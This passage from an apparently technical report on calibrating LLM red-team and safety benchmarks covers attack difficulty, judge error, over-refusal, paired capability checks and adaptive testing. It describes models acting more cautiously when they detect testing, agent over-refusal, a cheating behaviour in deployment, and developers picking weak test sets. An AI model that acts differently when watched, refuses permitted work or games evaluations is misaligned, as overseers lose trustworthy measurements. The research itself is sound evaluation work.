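Sets built from strong attacks also seem to include some that even the most vulnerable models resist. The highest attack success rate on SK Telecom's set of 224 Korean attacks was 66%. When researchers reran the 44 contest attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most vulnerable model still resisted about a fifth of them, though this figure is rough because there were so few attacks.

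Outside safety, floors certainly exist. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports a group of 52 items on which 47 models all scored zero.

Safety benchmarks may show no floor because of the models they test. HELM Safety and similar leaderboards mostly test finished chat models, which have had at least some safety training. A developer comparing early training checkpoints, or models with their safety training removed, might find that HarmBench attacks succeed against nearly all of them nearly every time. The Anthropic collection could measure the differences between these models better. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* notes that a saturated dataset may still measure weaker models well.

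## Whether measured difficulty reflects robustness

A test set can have attacks at every level of measured difficulty and still rank models wrongly if the measurements reflect something other than robustness. A harmless request that every sensible model answers gets the same scores as an attack that succeeds against every model. A model too weak to carry out a harmful task scores as well as one that refuses it, and an attack that the judge wrongly marks as successful counts as much as a real success. Calibration can't separate these cases because it uses only the binary score for each response.

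### Five kinds of validity evidence

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, divides the evidence for a test's validity into five kinds. Each one raises a question about red-team sets:

| Kind of evidence | What to check in a red-team set |
|---|---|
| Content | Are the requests really harmful, and do they represent the attacks the set is meant to cover? |
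| Response processes | Why do models resist or fail, and how does the judge reach its decisions? |
| Internal structure | Do the attacks measure one kind of robustness or several? |
| Relations to other variables | Do scores agree with other measures of robustness and predict failures in use? |
| Consequences | What do developers and buyers do because of the scores? |

The list draws heavily on the work of the psychologist Samuel Messick, who treated all such evidence as part of one judgement about what a score means. He also identified construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance as the two main threats to validity. Michael Kane, another test theorist, started from the claim someone wants to make with a score and looked for evidence for each step from the score to that claim. On this view, validity applies to the claims made from a red-team set's scores, not to the set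 itself. The scores may support the claim that model A refuses plain requests more often than model B, but not the claim that A is safer to deploy. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies Kane's approach to the question of whether one safety benchmark for AI agents can stand in for another.

Few AI benchmarks would do well on all five. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses in the phenomena measured, the tasks and the scoring that undermined claims based on the benchmarks.

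### Harmless requests that look like strong attacks

A weak test set can look strong if many of its requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests in Chu and colleagues' comparison of jailbreaks, which has ten requests for each of 16 kinds of use that providers' policies forbid. Even without a jailbreak, the requests had an ASR of 31% to 52%, depending on the model. In some categories, including adult content, the ASR was 80% to 94%, so either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests weren't harmful.

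The researchers checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy from around the time of the study. Answering would clearly violate the policy for only one request. Seven were borderline and two were clearly not violations. Many requests asked only whether the model could do something forbidden, such as generate campaign materials for different demographic groups, so a model could say yes without producing any. The one clear violation asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks were especially successful in this category, with an ASR above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

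Harmless requests like these look like strong attacks in a calibration, and they also reward models for refusing requests they should answer. In a set of 90 real attacks and 10 harmless requests, a model that resists every attack and answers every harmless request scores 90%, while a model that refuses everything scores 100%. Harmless requests distort the ranking most among robust models, because a typical set has few real attacks that can tell those models apart.

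Evaluators have to read the items to find the mislabelled ones, because deleting every item that beats the whole panel would also remove the strongest real attacks. If they start with the items that have the highest measured difficulty, they will probably find most of the mislabelled ones quickly.

Chouldechova and colleagues raise a related problem with comparing categories. If a model has a higher attack success rate (ASR) on adult content than on hate speech, the adult-content requests may simply be stronger attacks. Calibrating both categories on one scale would help, but only after removing the harmless requests.

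### Weak models that resist by failing

Evaluators also need to know why an attack failed. The model may have recognised the harm and refused, misunderstood the request, or tried to help and failed. Gaikwad's test model is an example of the last case, because it could not write Yoruba lyrics fluently enough to breach copyright.

Some benchmark scores don't distinguish between a model that refuses a harmful task and one that fails at it. AgentHarm gives AI agents harmful tasks with several steps and measures the share of each task's grading criteria that the agent meets. Wang and colleagues subtract the average share from 1 to get a safety score, so an agent that tries a harmful task and fails can get the same score as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest of the 18 models they tested, had the highest safety score, 0.89. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.39.

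Llama-3.1-8B may have scored well because it was incompetent, but it may also have been overcautious. When the researchers asked it to judge records of other agents' behaviour, it recognised only 4% of the harmless ones as harmless. Weak models didn't generally score well. Mistral-Nemo had the lowest score of the 18 models on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between GPQA and AgentHarm scores is about 0.1.

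The evidence is clearer for attacks that plant harmful text in a model's reasoning. In a 2025 experiment reported in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, researchers asked models a harmless question and planted a harmful one, with a short jailbreak, in their reasoning. In each model family, the smallest model resisted most often. It was also the most likely to carry on with the harmless question, so much of its resistance came from ignoring the planted text rather than refusing it.

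*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) similarly found that models that produced better travel plans, articles or code tended to have higher attack success rates. A successful jailbreak may also leave a weak model unable to do the harmful task well. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, report that jailbreaks reduced weaker models' performance on ordinary tasks far more than stronger models'.

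Panfilov and colleagues found the opposite overall, with more capable targets usually resisting attacks better. Both results can be true because a model needs some capability both to recognise a disguised attack and to carry out what the attacker wants.

#### How this breaks the two-parameter model

The two-parameter model assumes that the chance of resisting an attack rises steadily with robustness. To allow for incapable models, let R be the chance that a model resists when it is able to carry out the request, and c the chance that it is able. Then:

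P(resist) = 1 − c(1 − R)

The table applies this to an attack with b = 1 and a = 1.5, assuming that the fragile models are also the least capable.

| | Fragile model (θ = −2) | Middling model (θ = 0) | Robust model (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to carry out the request (c) | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Resists if able (R) | 1% | 18% | 82% |
| Resists overall | 90% | 51% | 82% |

The fragile model gets the best result of the three. A two-parameter curve cannot fall and then rise, so even the best fit is poor. For a panel with equal numbers of these models, the best fit has a discrimination of about −0.1 and a difficulty of nearly 10, although the true difficulty is 1. Software that allows only positive discriminations would instead fit a shallow rising curve with a very negative difficulty, making the same attack look extremely weak.

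A guessing parameter wouldn't solve this problem, because the curve would still have to rise from its minimum. Evaluators can check for the problem by ranking models by their robustness to the other attacks and plotting how often models at each level resist this one, since a dip in the middle may indicate the problem.

#### Paired capability checks

A more direct check is to pair each attack with a harmless task that requires the same skills. If an attack instructs an agent to find someone's private details and email them to a stranger, the harmless task could be to find a shop's opening hours and email them to the user. If the model fails the harmless task, its resistance to the attack is probably weak evidence about its safeguards.

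Suppose model A resists 70 of 100 attacks and model B resists 62. A fails the harmless version of 50 attacks and resists 48 of those, so it resists only 22 (44%) of the 50 it could carry out. B fails the harmless version of five attacks, resists all five, and resists 57 (60%) of the other 95. A has the higher overall score even though B resists a larger share of the attacks it could carry out.

Those two percentages cover different attacks, and the 50 that A can carry out may be simpler. A fairer comparison would use only attacks whose harmless versions both models can do, or would adjust for difficulty.

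Kane would say that whether to make this correction depends on the claim. A regulator who wants to know how much harm a model could do today can count its incompetence as protection, but a developer who wants to know whether the same safeguards would work on a more capable successor can't.

#### Models that behave differently when tested

A model may also resist an attack because it recognises that it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for signs of this using a person-fit statistic, which measures how unlikely a model's pattern of results is given its estimated robustness. A model that resists strong attacks but fails on weak ones gets a suspicious value, even if its total score looks normal.

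Person-fit was tested on models told to be extra cautious during tests. It flagged 90% of runs when the caution applied only to a model's weakest harm category, and 97% when it applied only after a trigger phrase. When the caution applied to every item, person-fit flagged 35%, because a uniformly cautious model looks like a more robust one. Comparing robustness with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of those cases, and the two checks together caught at least 94% in every condition. At the threshold used, person-fit also flagged 10% of unaltered models. The cautious models were following instructions, and a model trained to hide its behaviour might be harder to detect.

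### How judge error hides differences

The judge's decisions are part of the response process too. Let α be the true share of successful attacks. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of resisted attacks that it wrongly counts as successful. With one response per goal, the expected ASR is:

E[ASR] = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

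Suppose the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.014. A model with a true attack success rate of 0.1% would have an expected measured rate of about 1.5%, and a model with a true rate of 1% would have an expected measured rate of about 2.3%. The tenfold difference in true rates would shrink to a factor of about 1.5 in the measured rates. To detect the difference reliably, evaluators would need roughly 4,600 responses from each model, compared with about 1,100 if the judge were perfect.

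They could also rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Correcting the attack success rate (ASR) for false positives works well when attacks often succeed, but when they rarely do, the result is very sensitive to the false positive rate (FPR). An observed ASR of 1.5% gives a corrected rate of about 0.6% if the FPR is 1.0%, and an impossible negative rate if the FPR is 1.8%.

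#### False successes on the weakest attacks

A false positive rate of 1.4% is realistic. In a judge audit from September 2026, Biroli sampled 10,000 responses from a 3-billion-parameter model to each of 400 harmful requests. Two judges, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier, scored all 4 million responses, and he labelled 500 by hand without knowing their verdicts. The weakest attacks in the set were the 20 requests that the model was least likely to fail. Among the responses to these requests that only Granite scored as successful attacks, he could classify 97, and only 2 of those were harmful. Granite had wrongly flagged about 1.4% of all responses to the 20 requests.

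Over the whole set, 14% of the successes recorded by the Granite judge were real, compared with 79% for the HarmBench judge. The choice of judge therefore changed how difficult the attacks appeared. With Granite, every request succeeded at least once in 10,000 attempts. When a success required both judges to agree, 39 of the 400 requests never succeeded.

In the same audit, Biroli also found three harmful responses among 96 that both judges had passed as safe. If the same share held for all of the 3.8 million or so responses the judges passed, they would have missed about 119,000 harmful ones, four times as many as they caught between them. This estimate rests on three responses and could easily be off by a factor of three. Still, a judge with many false positives may not overstate the true rate.

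*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found more generally, using 6,442 human-labelled responses, that language model judges were only slightly better than chance on average at recognising successful attacks. Methods that try many variations of a prompt and keep the best benefited disproportionately from false positives.

#### Judges that treat models differently

If a judge made the same errors on every model, the ASRs would be wrong but the ranking would usually stay the same. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the ranking can easily change when the errors differ. In their example, two models both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected measured ASR is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. This happens, for instance, if the judge's TPR and FPR are 0.76 and 0.16 on the first model and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Reporting the judge's overall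 accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same for both models.

A model's style of refusal can cause such differences. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept audio, compared a judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe responses and missed three of the 186 unsafe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal, followed by harmless material such as an explanation of the danger or advice on prevention. A model that refuses in one sentence may therefore get a better score than an equally robust model that adds such material.

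Changing the judge has reversed which of two models appeared more robust. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the attack success rate (ASR) was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target model and attack method. This requires a sample of human labels for each, which is expensive, but without it evaluators can't tell whether a difference in ASR comes from robustness or scoring.

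### What a single difficulty scale measures

Giving each attack a single difficulty assumes that robustness is one attribute. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption on their eight benchmarks with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying attributes that could explain the correlations between scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation in models' abilities and fitted the data badly. Two explained 69%, and three explained 77% with a good fit.

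The three factors are labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness runs from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which are all made up of harmful requests, to OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer make up the truthfulness factor, and AdvBench and a health benchmark make up contextual harm.

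The five benchmarks of harmful requests are therefore spread over all three factors, and attacks from AdvBench and HarmBench may not belong on the same difficulty scale. The scoring could explain part of this separation. Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and the health benchmark use text-matching rules, so models with similar refusal phrases could do well on both. The researchers say that their names for the factors only summarise the pattern, and that they can't clearly tell from the data whether there are two factors or three.

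#### Over-refusal

As mentioned earlier, scores on two refusal benchmarks have correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, so each shares about 45% to 59% of its variation with OR-Bench-Hard. Much of what HarmBench measures may therefore be a general readiness to refuse.

The correlations don't prove that models refuse indiscriminately, because even careful models may sometimes refuse harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard that closely resemble harmful ones. To separate caution from poor judgement, evaluators would need to compare how often models refuse harmful and harmless requests at several levels of similarity.

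Scoring rules can make this worse. Wang and colleagues studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of agents' behaviour are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. Always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge that share is 52.7%, so this strategy scores 0.690. That is higher than five of the 21 models tested, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. If the score were instead the average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records, the strategy would get 0.5, the same as random guessing.

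#### Safety and reasoning in the same benchmark

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) looks for several attributes within individual benchmarks. It fits a multidimensional item response model to the results of 100 open-weight models on over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark measures. Two main dimensions emerged, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning.

The table gives correlations between models' benchmark scores and their positions on the two dimensions. Ai2 lists the safety correlations with the opposite sign, apparently because a dimension's direction is arbitrary, so the table reverses their signs.

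| Benchmark | Safety | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.84 | −0.16 |
| XSTest | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge) | −0.21 | −0.89 |

The first three benchmarks mostly measure what they are meant to. BBQ and WMDP do not measure the same kind of safety. WMDP counts a lack of dangerous knowledge as safety, so models that reason better score worse.

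Some benchmarks also contain groups of items that behave differently. HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text were much less closely related to safety than its other requests. In WildJailbreak, the 250 harmless prompts were more closely related to reasoning, while the 2,000 harmful ones were related to safety. A single difficulty scale for either benchmark would mix these groups.

Ai2's model correctly predicted 79% of held-out individual responses, compared with 70% for a baseline that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. The analysis includes no model released after March 2025, and different benchmarks could produce other dimensions. Six of the 16 benchmarks tested reasoning, which helps explain why reasoning appears here but not in the three factors from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

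#### An average that may fit no model

If there are two kinds of robustness, an attack's difficulty on a single scale is an average over the panel. Suppose one attack tests only the ability to refuse plain requests and another tests only the ability to spot disguised ones. Each attack requires a level of 1 in the ability it tests, with a = 1.5. Model X has a level of 2 in refusing plain requests and 0 in spotting disguised ones, and model Y has the reverse.

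Model X resists the plain attack 82% of the time and the disguised one 18% of the time, while model Y does the reverse. In a panel with equal numbers of each type of model, both attacks succeed half the time and so get the same difficulty score. That score summarizes the panel fairly but is a poor predictor of how often either model will resist either attack.

This also affects coverage, because a set might appear to run evenly from weak to strong attacks yet have only plain requests at the weak end and only disguised ones at the strong end. Its scores would then reflect how well fragile models refuse plain requests and how well robust models detect disguises. To avoid this, evaluators would have to check the spread of difficulty separately for each kind of attack they can distinguish in the data.

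### Attacks that work differently on different groups of models

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test-takers from two groups have the same overall ability but different chances of getting it right. For example, an attack written in the style of one company's training data might be unusually strong against that company's models. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter notes that a judge whose error rate varies between models creates the same kind of problem.

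A standard test for DIF matches test-takers by total score and compares the groups' odds of success at each score level. It takes a lot of data. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) used 42,176 questions from American school tests and excluded any with fewer than 100 test-takers in either group. On average, more than 1,300 girls and 1,300 boys took each remaining question.

No red-team panel is nearly large enough to test reliably whether an attack's difficulty differs between groups of models. The 192-model panel of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could be split into 36 Qwen models and 156 others. For an attack that about half of the models resist, with a discrimination of a = 1.5, this comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 units of difficulty or more. Testing 400 attacks at the usual 5% significance level would also produce about 20 false alarms. The comparison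 would be even less reliable in practice because the Qwen models are related, so their results are not independent.

In other fields, difficulty can differ greatly between languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the difficulty of the same questions in English and in other languages. On average across languages, difficulty differed significantly from English for 48.3% of the questions tested in a set of school mathematics problems and 31.8% of those tested in MMLU. The average shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 units respectively, both larger than the gap between neighbouring levels in the mixed set of 30 attacks described earlier. These are capability questions, but the results give good reason not to reuse an English attack's difficulty for its translation.

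If incapable models resist most of the attacks in a set because they lack the ability to comply, their total scores are inflated too, and matching by total score won't make any single attack stand out. DIF tests can therefore find unusual attacks but not a bias shared by the whole set. Paired capability checks can detect a shared bias because they use information from outside the set.

### Do the scores predict failures in use?

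If two benchmarks measure the same attribute, their scores should agree. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench do, with a correlation of 0.89. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks of harmful StrongREJECT prompts, after adjusting for models' knowledge. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, because the comparison had only 19 models.

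Small panels of models can also produce spurious correlations. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between safety on AgentHarm and the ability to recognise harmless records with seven models, but it was 0.02 with 18. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Agreement between two tests doesn't show that either predicts what happens after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that anyone who bases important safety claims on these scores still needs evidence that the scores are predictive.

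The best direct evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast whether kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common when the company released a new model. One method compared the old and new models on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluations, which consist of real users' prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Among categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the right direction 54% of the time, little better than chance.

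The other method took a representative sample of conversations with the old model, removed the model's last response from each and had the new model respond instead. This predicted the right direction 92% of the time in the same categories. Models were also much less likely to recognise these conversations as tests than they were with traditional evaluations.

The way OpenAI selected the challenging prompts may explain part of their poor performance. Prompts chosen because an older model failed them can make a newer model look better even if it isn't, as in the earlier example of adversarial filtering. The comparison is also small, covering only a few releases and only disallowed content, such as sexual material.

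For GPT-5.4, the simulations underestimated the rate of one form of cheating by a factor of 21, and their predictions across all 20 categories were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

This result weakens the case for using adversarial prompts to forecast ordinary misbehaviour, but it doesn't show that red-team sets fail to measure robustness. Most users aren't attacking the model, so a change in how often it misbehaves with them may have little to do with how it handles a determined attacker. Williams and colleagues regard traditional evaluations as crucial for stress tests and for rare, severe failures. To test a red-team set fairly, researchers would have to compare its scores with the success of real attacks on the released model. No published study seems to have done this with calibrated attack difficulties.

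Deployed models also often run inside other software, which can change their behaviour. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models both directly and inside scaffolds, programs that divide up or route a model's work. With one simple scaffold that split tasks into parts, the models had about one additional safety failure for every 14 cases. A difficulty estimate from plain prompts may therefore understate how hard the same attack is for a deployed system to resist.

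### What people do with the scores

The remaining kind of evidence concerns consequences, which Messick considered part of validity. If buyers choose models by refusal rates alone, developers have a reason to make their models refuse more, and users with legitimate questions are refused more often. This also makes the scores less valid, because they increasingly reflect over-refusal.

Ai2 warns that someone could use its estimates of how informative each item is to remove the most revealing safety questions from a benchmark, making it easier for an unsafe model to pass. It published the method anyway because existing tools already make this possible. Estimates of attack difficulty carry the same risk. A developer could use them to choose a test set that covers many topics but contains almost no attacks strong enough to succeed against its own model.

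## Building test sets that cover the range

A developer can easily leave strong attacks out of a test set without anyone noticing, unless someone has decided in advance how many it should contain. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter recommends writing this number down in a test specification. Evaluators then collect attacks, calibrate them, compare the result with the specification and commission more attacks where there are too few.

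### Writing the specification

The chapter's specification has four parts: a list of attack categories, a minimum number of items for each category, a target spread of difficulty within each category, and rules for deciding whether an attack succeeded.

For example, an evaluator who wants to cover fraud, privacy and harassment might call attacks weak if b is between −3 and −1, middling if it is between −1 and 1, and strong if it is between 1 and 3. The three categories and three bands make nine cells, and she might require at least ten attacks in each.

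Her scoring rules specify the judge, the success criterion and the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because allowing 50 instead of one moves an attack with a = 1.5 up the scale by 2.8 units, enough to turn every weak attack into a middling or strong one. The specification should also include the reference panel, since a value such as b = 1 can't be interpreted without it.

### Collecting and calibrating the attacks

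The Stanford chapter distinguishes structured red teaming, in which testers get a category and a difficulty target, from unstructured red teaming, in which they get only broad instructions. It describes unstructured red teaming as useful for finding unexpected failures and generating candidate items, but insufficient for standardised measurement. Its own procedure uses experts for depth and language models for breadth.

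Writers can aim for a target difficulty, but evaluators must calibrate the attacks to know whether they meet it. Evaluators can then draw different tests from the item bank of calibrated attacks. For example, a screening test might sample every category, while a deeper test might use only the strong privacy attacks.

Suppose the evaluator collects 100 attacks from crowdworkers, specialists and a language model, runs them on 50 models and sorts them by estimated difficulty. To keep the arithmetic simple, every attack has a = 1.5 and lies in the middle of its band, at b = −2, 0 or 2. The last column gives the standard error for a robust model (θ = 2):

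| | Weak | Middling | Strong | Standard error at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 14 | 12 | 10 | 0.38 |
| Privacy | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Harassment | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0.39 |
| All attacks | 46 | 34 | 20 | 0.26 |

The grid shows that the set can barely distinguish robust models on privacy. She would miss this if she checked only the categories or only the overall spread of difficulty, because privacy has 32 attacks, more than the 30 she asked for, and the whole set has 20 strong attacks and a small standard error. Perhaps the specialists labelled ten privacy attacks "strong" and the panel resisted them more often than the specialists expected.

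Adding ten strong privacy attacks would reduce the standard error for privacy from 0.87 to 0.38. Adding ten middling ones would reduce it only to 0.65, and adding ten weak ones only to 0.85. If 30% of new candidates turn out to be strong, she needs to commission about 33 to get ten. Some will look strong only because a few models happened to fail, so she should collect fresh responses to the ones she picks before counting the cell as full.

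A test builder can add new attacks without recalibrating the whole bank. Sun and colleagues keep the panel's robustness values (θ) fixed and estimate only the new attack's difficulty (b). In their one-parameter model, the best estimate is the b at which the expected number of passes across the panel equals the observed number. For example, if models at θ = −1, 1 and 3 each face an attack ten times and resist it 1, 5 and 9 times, the observed total is 15. The expected total is also 15 when b = 1, so that is the estimate. This puts the new attack on the existing scale, as long as the panel's models have not changed.

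Surplus attacks can also be a problem, because the 46 weak ones dominate a simple average score. Sun and colleagues thin out a set by choosing how many items to keep, spacing that many target difficulties along the scale, and taking the nearest unused item to each. This method produced the improved rankings on eight mathematics benchmarks described earlier. Removing the same number of items at random produced only about an eighth of that improvement, so most of the gain came from the spread of difficulty. However, thinning can't add attacks to an empty cell.

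### Rewriting items to fill a gap

Sun and colleagues' program BenchFill fills gaps by rewriting existing items to a target difficulty. It finds the widest gap in difficulty between neighbouring items and sets the target at the midpoint. It then takes the four items closest to that target and has a language model rewrite each one into four variants. The model receives the target difficulty and up to 16 nearby items with their difficulties.

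Another language model, GPT-5.4, discards variants with wrong reference answers. BenchFill runs the rest on the panel to estimate their difficulty and adds them to the pool of items it can rewrite next round, so the variants tend to get closer to the target. The search ends when a variant is within 0.01 of the target, on a scale from 0 to 1, or after eight rounds. At least three human experts then check the closest variant.

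Sun and colleagues tested BenchFill on eight benchmarks, adding three items to each. This cut the sum of the three largest gaps by between 21.09% and 38.88%, and by 32.67% on average. A simpler method, which rewrote randomly chosen items and produced the same number of variants, cut it by 17.52% on average. Three perfectly placed items would have cut it by 35.06% on average.

Even when three new items are placed perfectly, they reduce the combined size of the three largest gaps by only about a third, because each item splits a gap without eliminating it. If the largest gaps are 0.20, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09, the top three add up to 0.42. Halving the largest remaining gap three times leaves a top three of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.09, which add up to 0.29, a 31% reduction.

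The researchers also tested whether filling a gap makes progress easier to detect. They fine-tuned one model for each of three 30-problem sets from the AIME mathematics contest, aiming to improve it around one of the set's gaps. None of the three models showed a statistically significant improvement on the original problems. All three did when a single BenchFill problem was added to the set, but none did when the added problem came from the simpler method.

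Nearly all of the measured gain came from the added problem. According to counts calculated from the reported averages, the models solved it 23, 27 and 32 more times in 32 attempts after fine-tuning. Across the 30 original problems, they gained only 1, 10 and 2 successes in 960 attempts. The experiment confirms that an item placed in a gap can detect improvement that the other items miss, but one problem can't show whether the models improved across the whole gap or only on problems very similar to the added one.

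#### Would this work for attacks?

All eight benchmarks measure capabilities, in areas such as mathematics, biology and instruction following. Rewritten attacks are harder to check than mathematics problems, which have correct answers, because a rewritten attack must also remain harmful. If the program is looking for stronger attacks, it can reach its target by making a request harmless, because models will answer the request and the attack will seem hard to resist. Human reviewers would need to check for this specifically.

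BenchFill also generates only items whose difficulty falls between that of existing items, so it can't add attacks stronger than the strongest one in the set. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes a method that can extend the range. It starts with a bank of generated items and keeps those that at least one panel model passes between 20% and 80% of the time. When a new model falls outside the range the panel covers, the method searches for new items near that model's limit and adds them to the scale.

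New attacks are difficult to place on the existing difficulty scale. If an attack beats every model whose robustness is already known, those models can only give a lower bound on its difficulty. The new model's responses can't determine its difficulty alone, because that model's robustness is also unknown. Evaluators need attacks that overlap in difficulty with the old bank so that they can extend the scale in steps.

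Running every candidate on a panel of models takes many responses. For a benchmark with 32 attempts per item, BenchFill's search could require up to 49,152 responses to fill one gap (128 variants × 12 models × 32 attempts). With four attempts per item, the maximum is 6,144.

Truong and colleagues avoid most of this work by training a language model to write questions at a requested difficulty. During training, their text-based predictor, described earlier, estimates each question's difficulty, so no panel has to answer it. The closer the estimate is to the requested difficulty, the higher the model's reward. But the model can learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, so evaluators should still run the final questions on real models.

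### Adaptive testing

Once evaluators have a bank that covers the range, they don't need to run all of it on every model. Computerised adaptive testing chooses each attack according to how the model handled the earlier ones. Spagliardi and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues both tried it on safety benchmarks. The procedure is:

1. Start with a guess at the model's robustness, usually θ = 0.
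2. Choose the unused attack that has the most Fisher information at that value.
3. Run the attack and have the judge score the response.
4. Re-estimate θ from all the results so far.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

In a bank where every attack has a = 1.5 and difficulties come in steps of half a unit, the test would start with an attack at b = 0. If the model resists, its estimated robustness rises to 0.49, so the next attack has b = 0.5. If the model resists again, the estimate rises to 0.87 and the next attack has b = 1. If that attack succeeds, the estimate falls to 0.60 and the test returns to b = 0.5. (These estimates use a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which keeps θ finite when a model has resisted everything so far.)

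According to the Stanford chapter, an adaptive test can use a third to a half as many items as a fixed test and be just as precise. The information formula gives a similar result for the mixed set of 30 attacks described earlier. Eleven attacks whose difficulty exactly matched a model at θ = 2 would measure it as precisely as all 30, and 16 matched attacks would be enough for a model at θ = 0. A real adaptive test needs a few more because the model's θ is unknown at the start.

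#### Results on safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues judged adaptive tests, like their fixed subsets, by how closely they reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten models left out of the calibration. The table gives the shortest adaptive test they tried that reached a rank correlation of 0.90, along with the better of two random selections of the same length. On SafetyBench, the adaptive test never reached 0.90.

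| Benchmark | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP-Bio | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The correlation of 0.90 on AIR-Bench is impressive, but a short test could score that high and still misorder similar models. If it swapped neighbours throughout a ranking of ten models (first with second, third with fourth and so on), the correlation would still be 0.94. Six items can therefore sort models roughly from fragile to robust, but a company choosing between two similar models would need many more.

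Random selection did as well as the adaptive test on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, it reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after more than 3,000, possibly because SafetyBench had results from only 29 models, which left 19 for calibration. Adaptive selection favours items with high estimated discrimination, whereas random selection doesn't use these estimates. With so few models, many of the high estimates are probably too high by chance.

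Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used far more models and measured how accurately a short test predicts a model's full score. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, predictions from about ten adaptively chosen items had 18% to 34% less error than predictions from ten random ones. At 25 items the advantage was 4% to 21%, and at 50 items random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

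The advantage shrinks partly because a benchmark has a limited number of highly informative items. Spagliardi and colleagues found that random and deliberate selections converged at about 50 items on AIR-Bench, which they attribute to the small number of items with high discrimination. Once an adaptive test has used those items, the rest come from much the same pool as a random test's.

#### Combining benchmarks

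A badly defined overall score can also make a short test rank models less accurately. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged scores across all eight of their benchmarks, including OR-Bench-Hard, on which models that refuse a lot score poorly. With 25 random items, the correlation with the full ranking was only 0.65. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that more refusal meant a higher score on every refusal benchmark, raised the correlation to 0.82. This helped more than switching from random selection to any other method they tried.

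The reversed average is easier to estimate, but it rewards over-refusal, so it isn't necessarily a better measure of safety. Reporting the two attributes separately avoids having to choose between the averages. This suggests running a separate adaptive test for each of the evaluator's three categories, since a single test might take most of its items from the category with the highest discriminations and measure the others poorly.

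### What adaptive selection cannot measure

An adaptive test can only choose from the attacks in its bank. Suppose the 30 strongest attacks in the bank all have b = 0, and the model under test is at θ = 3. The test will soon select those 30, because they are the most informative available. Its estimate will then be no more precise than that of a fixed test made of the same 30.

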